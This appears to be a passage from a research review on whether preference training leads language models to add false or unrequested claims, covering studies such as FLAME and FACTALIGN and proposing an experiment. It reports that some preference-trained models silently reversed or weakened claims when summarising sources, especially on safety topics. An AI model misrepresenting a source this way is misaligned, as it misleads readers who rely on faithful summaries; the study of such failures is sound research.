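*FLAME* therefore changes both stages of training. For requests that call for facts, supervised training uses answers sampled from the base model instead of answers written by people. Preference training adds pairs in which the answer with the largest share of correct facts is preferred to the one with the smallest. With both changes, the biographies averaged 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 false ones. On general requests, the model did about as well as the ordinary version, winning 51.2% of comparisons with it. The changes removed most of the extra errors that preference training had introduced, without making the model less informative. Part of the reduction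 came from the model giving less detail about obscure people.

### Preference training that rewards accuracy

*FLAME* is one of several studies in which researchers changed what the training rewards. Their results show that preference training does not always make models less truthful.

In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to reduce hallucination. GPT-4 listed the false statements in a model's answers and rewrote each answer, up to five times, until it found none. They then trained a reward model to score the corrected answer above the original. In the small model Alpaca, this training lowered the share of answers with a false statement from 65% to 55% on open-domain questions and from 79% to 64% on educational ones, but made almost no difference in science (48% to 47%). In Vicuna, another small model, the share fell by about 11 percentage points on open-domain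 questions and 1 in science. The answers also became more concise. Some reduction in false statements was to be expected, because the training favored answers without known errors. GPT-4 both corrected the training answers and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid statements that GPT-4 marks as false.

Ordinary preference data doesn't have that property. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) trained four small models on a widely used set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, fell by 25% on average. Most of the drop came from the supervised stage, as with the biographies in *FLAME*. The result is only weak support for the argument, because the largest model had only 7 billion parameters and choosing among set answers differs from deciding what to add to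 a text.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't always reduce the number of false claims. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, rewarded models for answers that were both accurate and rich in facts, and tested them with prompts that asked for as many details as possible. Google's small model Gemma 2B went from 66.8 claims per answer to 135.1, and the share that Wikipedia supported rose from 77.4% to 79.6%. By these figures, the number of unsupported claims per answer still nearly doubled, from about 15 to about 28, because the answers had so many more claims. Llama 3 8B's answers grew only from 121.5 claims to 132.6 and its accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, so its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to about 29.

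Huang and Chen also trained Gemma on general preference data alone, with nothing about accuracy. The share of supported claims fell from 77.4% before any preference training to 69.9%, which is worse for someone who wants no false additions. They describe this version as more factual because their combined score, which also rewards the number of claims, went up.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, shows the conflict between saying more and being right most clearly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with two rewards. The first is for correctly including facts from a checklist of verified facts that the base model can state. The second is a truthfulness score for every claim in the answer. The coverage and accuracy figures in the table come from questions based on Wikipedia.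 The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on a different set of questions.

| Reward | Coverage (target of 32 facts, %) | Claims supported (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.1 | 43.5 | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 |
| Both, in the best combination | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 |

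With the truthfulness reward alone, the model learned to give little information. Combining the two rewards improved both coverage and accuracy over the base model, so training for informative answers doesn't have to increase the error rate. The checklist version won 95% of comparisons even though it was slightly less accurate than the base model, including on the judge's set of questions (67.2% against 68.5%). The truthfulness version was the most accurate but lost most of its comparisons, so a developer who trained only for wins would have kept the less accurate checklist version.

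All these models were answering from memory. The preference data determined whether they became more or less accurate. The same should be true of rewriting, but only if the data includes rewriting examples. *TrueBrief* (2026), for instance, applies direct preference optimisation to summaries, with hallucination-free summaries as the preferred outputs.

### Does the habit carry over to rewriting?

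Unlike a model asked for a biography, which has to recall every fact from its training, a model asked to simplify a leaflet has the facts in front of it. It can write a longer version by repeating points or using more words, without adding claims. Length is therefore less closely linked to error in rewriting, and the number of added claims is what matters.

Suppose a rewrite has 20 claims that restate the source, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is about 18%. Adding five claims from memory, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, raises it to

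$$1 - 0.99^{20} \times 0.9^{5} \approx 0.52$$

or 52%. These rates are made up, but a gap in this direction is realistic, since Chan and colleagues found support for far more of GPT-5.2's simplified claims than of its explanations. If preference training makes models add even a few claims to texts that didn't need them, it could do real damage. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and no published study seems to have counted additions by the base, supervised and preference-trained versions of one model when they simplify, explain or polish accurate texts.

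When Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT in 2022, labellers checked outputs on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, for information that the input lacked. They found it in 41% of outputs from the base model, GPT-3, and 21% of those from the preference-trained models. On this evidence, training for helpfulness roughly halved the rate. But a chart in the same paper shows an even lower rate for the version with only supervised training, so the preference stage seems to have undone part of the improvement. This is roughly what we would expect if preference training encourages additions. The evidence is indirect, however, because the labellers recorded only whether an output contained made-up information, the tasks included answering questions about a text, and the models are now very old.

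The best recent comparison is *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 model versions summarised 940 pairs of documents. Each document reports the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair are identical except that one contains a claim the model agrees with and the other contains a conflicting claim, such as health misinformation. A summary passed if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The researchers then subtracted the pass rate for the conflicting claims from the pass rate for the claims the models agreed with.

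This gap grew with preference training. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published intermediate versions, it rose from 4.2 percentage points after supervised training to 31.2 after direct preference optimisation. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 5.0 to 11.3. The type of failure also changed. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries in which Tulu 3 70B silently reported the opposite of the source rose from 6.2% after supervised training to 46.9% after preference training. A habit learned in preference training can evidently carry over to a task where the model should only report what a text says.

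The models seem to have carried over a habit of avoiding harmful claims, though, rather than of giving longer, more helpful answers. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the training without its safety data, summaries on safety-related topics became 7.5 points more faithful after the preference stage, while those of factual and mathematical claims became slightly less faithful. Silent reversals also nearly disappeared when seven models summarised real posts containing health misinformation, where the most common error was weakening a claim.

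The results for accurate source texts are reassuring but limited. When summarising directly, all the models, at every stage of training, reported nearly every claim they agreed with. In a further test on OLMo 3 7B, the researchers took a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries and calculated which ones each version of the model assigned higher probabilities to. Outside the safety topics, the finished model favoured the faithful summaries more strongly than the base model did. That counts against the fourth premise. But the test checks only whether the source's main claim survives, so a summary that reported the claim correctly and then added an invented sample size would pass.

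Studies of fully trained models don't suggest a strong general tendency to add unrequested material. Liao and colleagues found almost no unsupported qualifications when they asked GPT-6 Astra only to polish text. Abdulhai and colleagues found that grammar edits made without an expert's comments changed essays very little. When models do add material, studying only the fully trained model can't show which stage of training is responsible.

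### Why Alpaca and Llama-2-Chat can't settle it

In FactPICO, Llama-2-Chat's summaries contained false additions far more often than Alpaca's. Both models had supervised training, but only Llama-2-Chat also had preference training. That might explain the difference, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it.

But the two models differ in nearly everything else. Alpaca is a version of the first Llama model, while Llama-2-Chat has a newer base model trained on more text. Their supervised training used different examples, and another language model wrote most of Alpaca's. Any of these differences could affect how much a model adds. The most important difference is that Alpaca mostly copied the abstracts instead of explaining them.

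*The Dawn After the Dark* shows how misleading such a comparison can be. On biomedical questions, a smaller share of Alpaca's answers contained a false statement than those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat (53.5% versus 58.7%), but on average a larger share of the statements in Alpaca's answers were false (24.4% versus 20.4%). The researchers explain that some models give shorter answers with fewer facts, which leaves less room for error but also tells the reader less. FactPICO's published results allow only the first kind of comparison.

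A fair comparison would test Llama-2-Chat against the same model just before its preference training. Researchers would also need to count true additions, because an increase in false ones could simply result from the trained model explaining more.

### Other possible causes

Additions could begin in pretraining, before a model is trained on ratings. The patterns a base model learns from ordinary text may be enough to make it invent a missing detail, such as a patient's age, or adopt the confident tone of science journalism.

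Supervised training may also encourage additions. People who write sample replies for training want to do a good job, so their replies tend to be complete and well explained. In both *FLAME* and *More RLHF, More Trust?*, this stage reduced accuracy more than the preference training that followed it. Nobody has shown that it affects rewriting in the same way, but attributing additions to reward models requires checking whether the model already made them before preference training.

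These causes can also combine. Pretraining could supply the invented age, supervised training could teach the model that a full case history is expected, and preference training could make such replies even more likely. In that case, changing the rewards would reduce the additions but not eliminate them.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have published versions of their models from several stages of training, so outside researchers could run the missing comparison now. They would give each version the same accurate texts and the same requests, ranging from "fix the grammar" to "explain this to a beginner". The texts should come from several genres and be new, so that no version has seen them in training. Having the texts' writers available would help, because only they can confirm some details, such as how long a trial lasted.

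Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so every version of the model would need the same few worked examples in its prompt. Those examples would have to be free of unrequested additions, or the models would start making them too. Since the examples could also suppress additions, the researchers should repeat the test on the later versions without the examples.

Annotators would mark each addition in a rewrite without knowing which model version wrote it, then record whether the request called for the addition and whether it is true. Counting both true and false additions would distinguish a model that adds more from one that is wrong more often. At least two people should read each rewrite, because annotators in earlier studies often disagreed about what counts as new.

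The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 10% of the supervised version's rewrites contain an unrequested addition and 15% of the preference-trained version's do. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance threshold, takes about 680 rewrites from each version if the two versions rewrite different texts. Giving both versions the same texts would usually reduce the number.

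| Main cause of additions | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and genre | The base model already adds as much as later versions, and more in genres with standard parts, such as case histories |
| Sample replies | Additions increase after supervised training and change little afterwards |
| Rewards for long, detailed answers | Additions increase after preference training, even for "fix the grammar" |
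| The request itself | Every version adds a lot for "explain this" and almost nothing for "fix the grammar" |

An increase in unrequested additions after preference training would not show which feature of the preferences caused it. Researchers could start from one supervised version and repeat the preference training with different data: the usual pairs, pairs in which the longer answer has no advantage, and pairs in which a rewrite with unrequested additions is always rejected. Zahraei and colleagues did something similar for summaries of disputed claims. They rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries were preferred, repeated only the preference training, and cut the gap from 21.6 points to 10.7.
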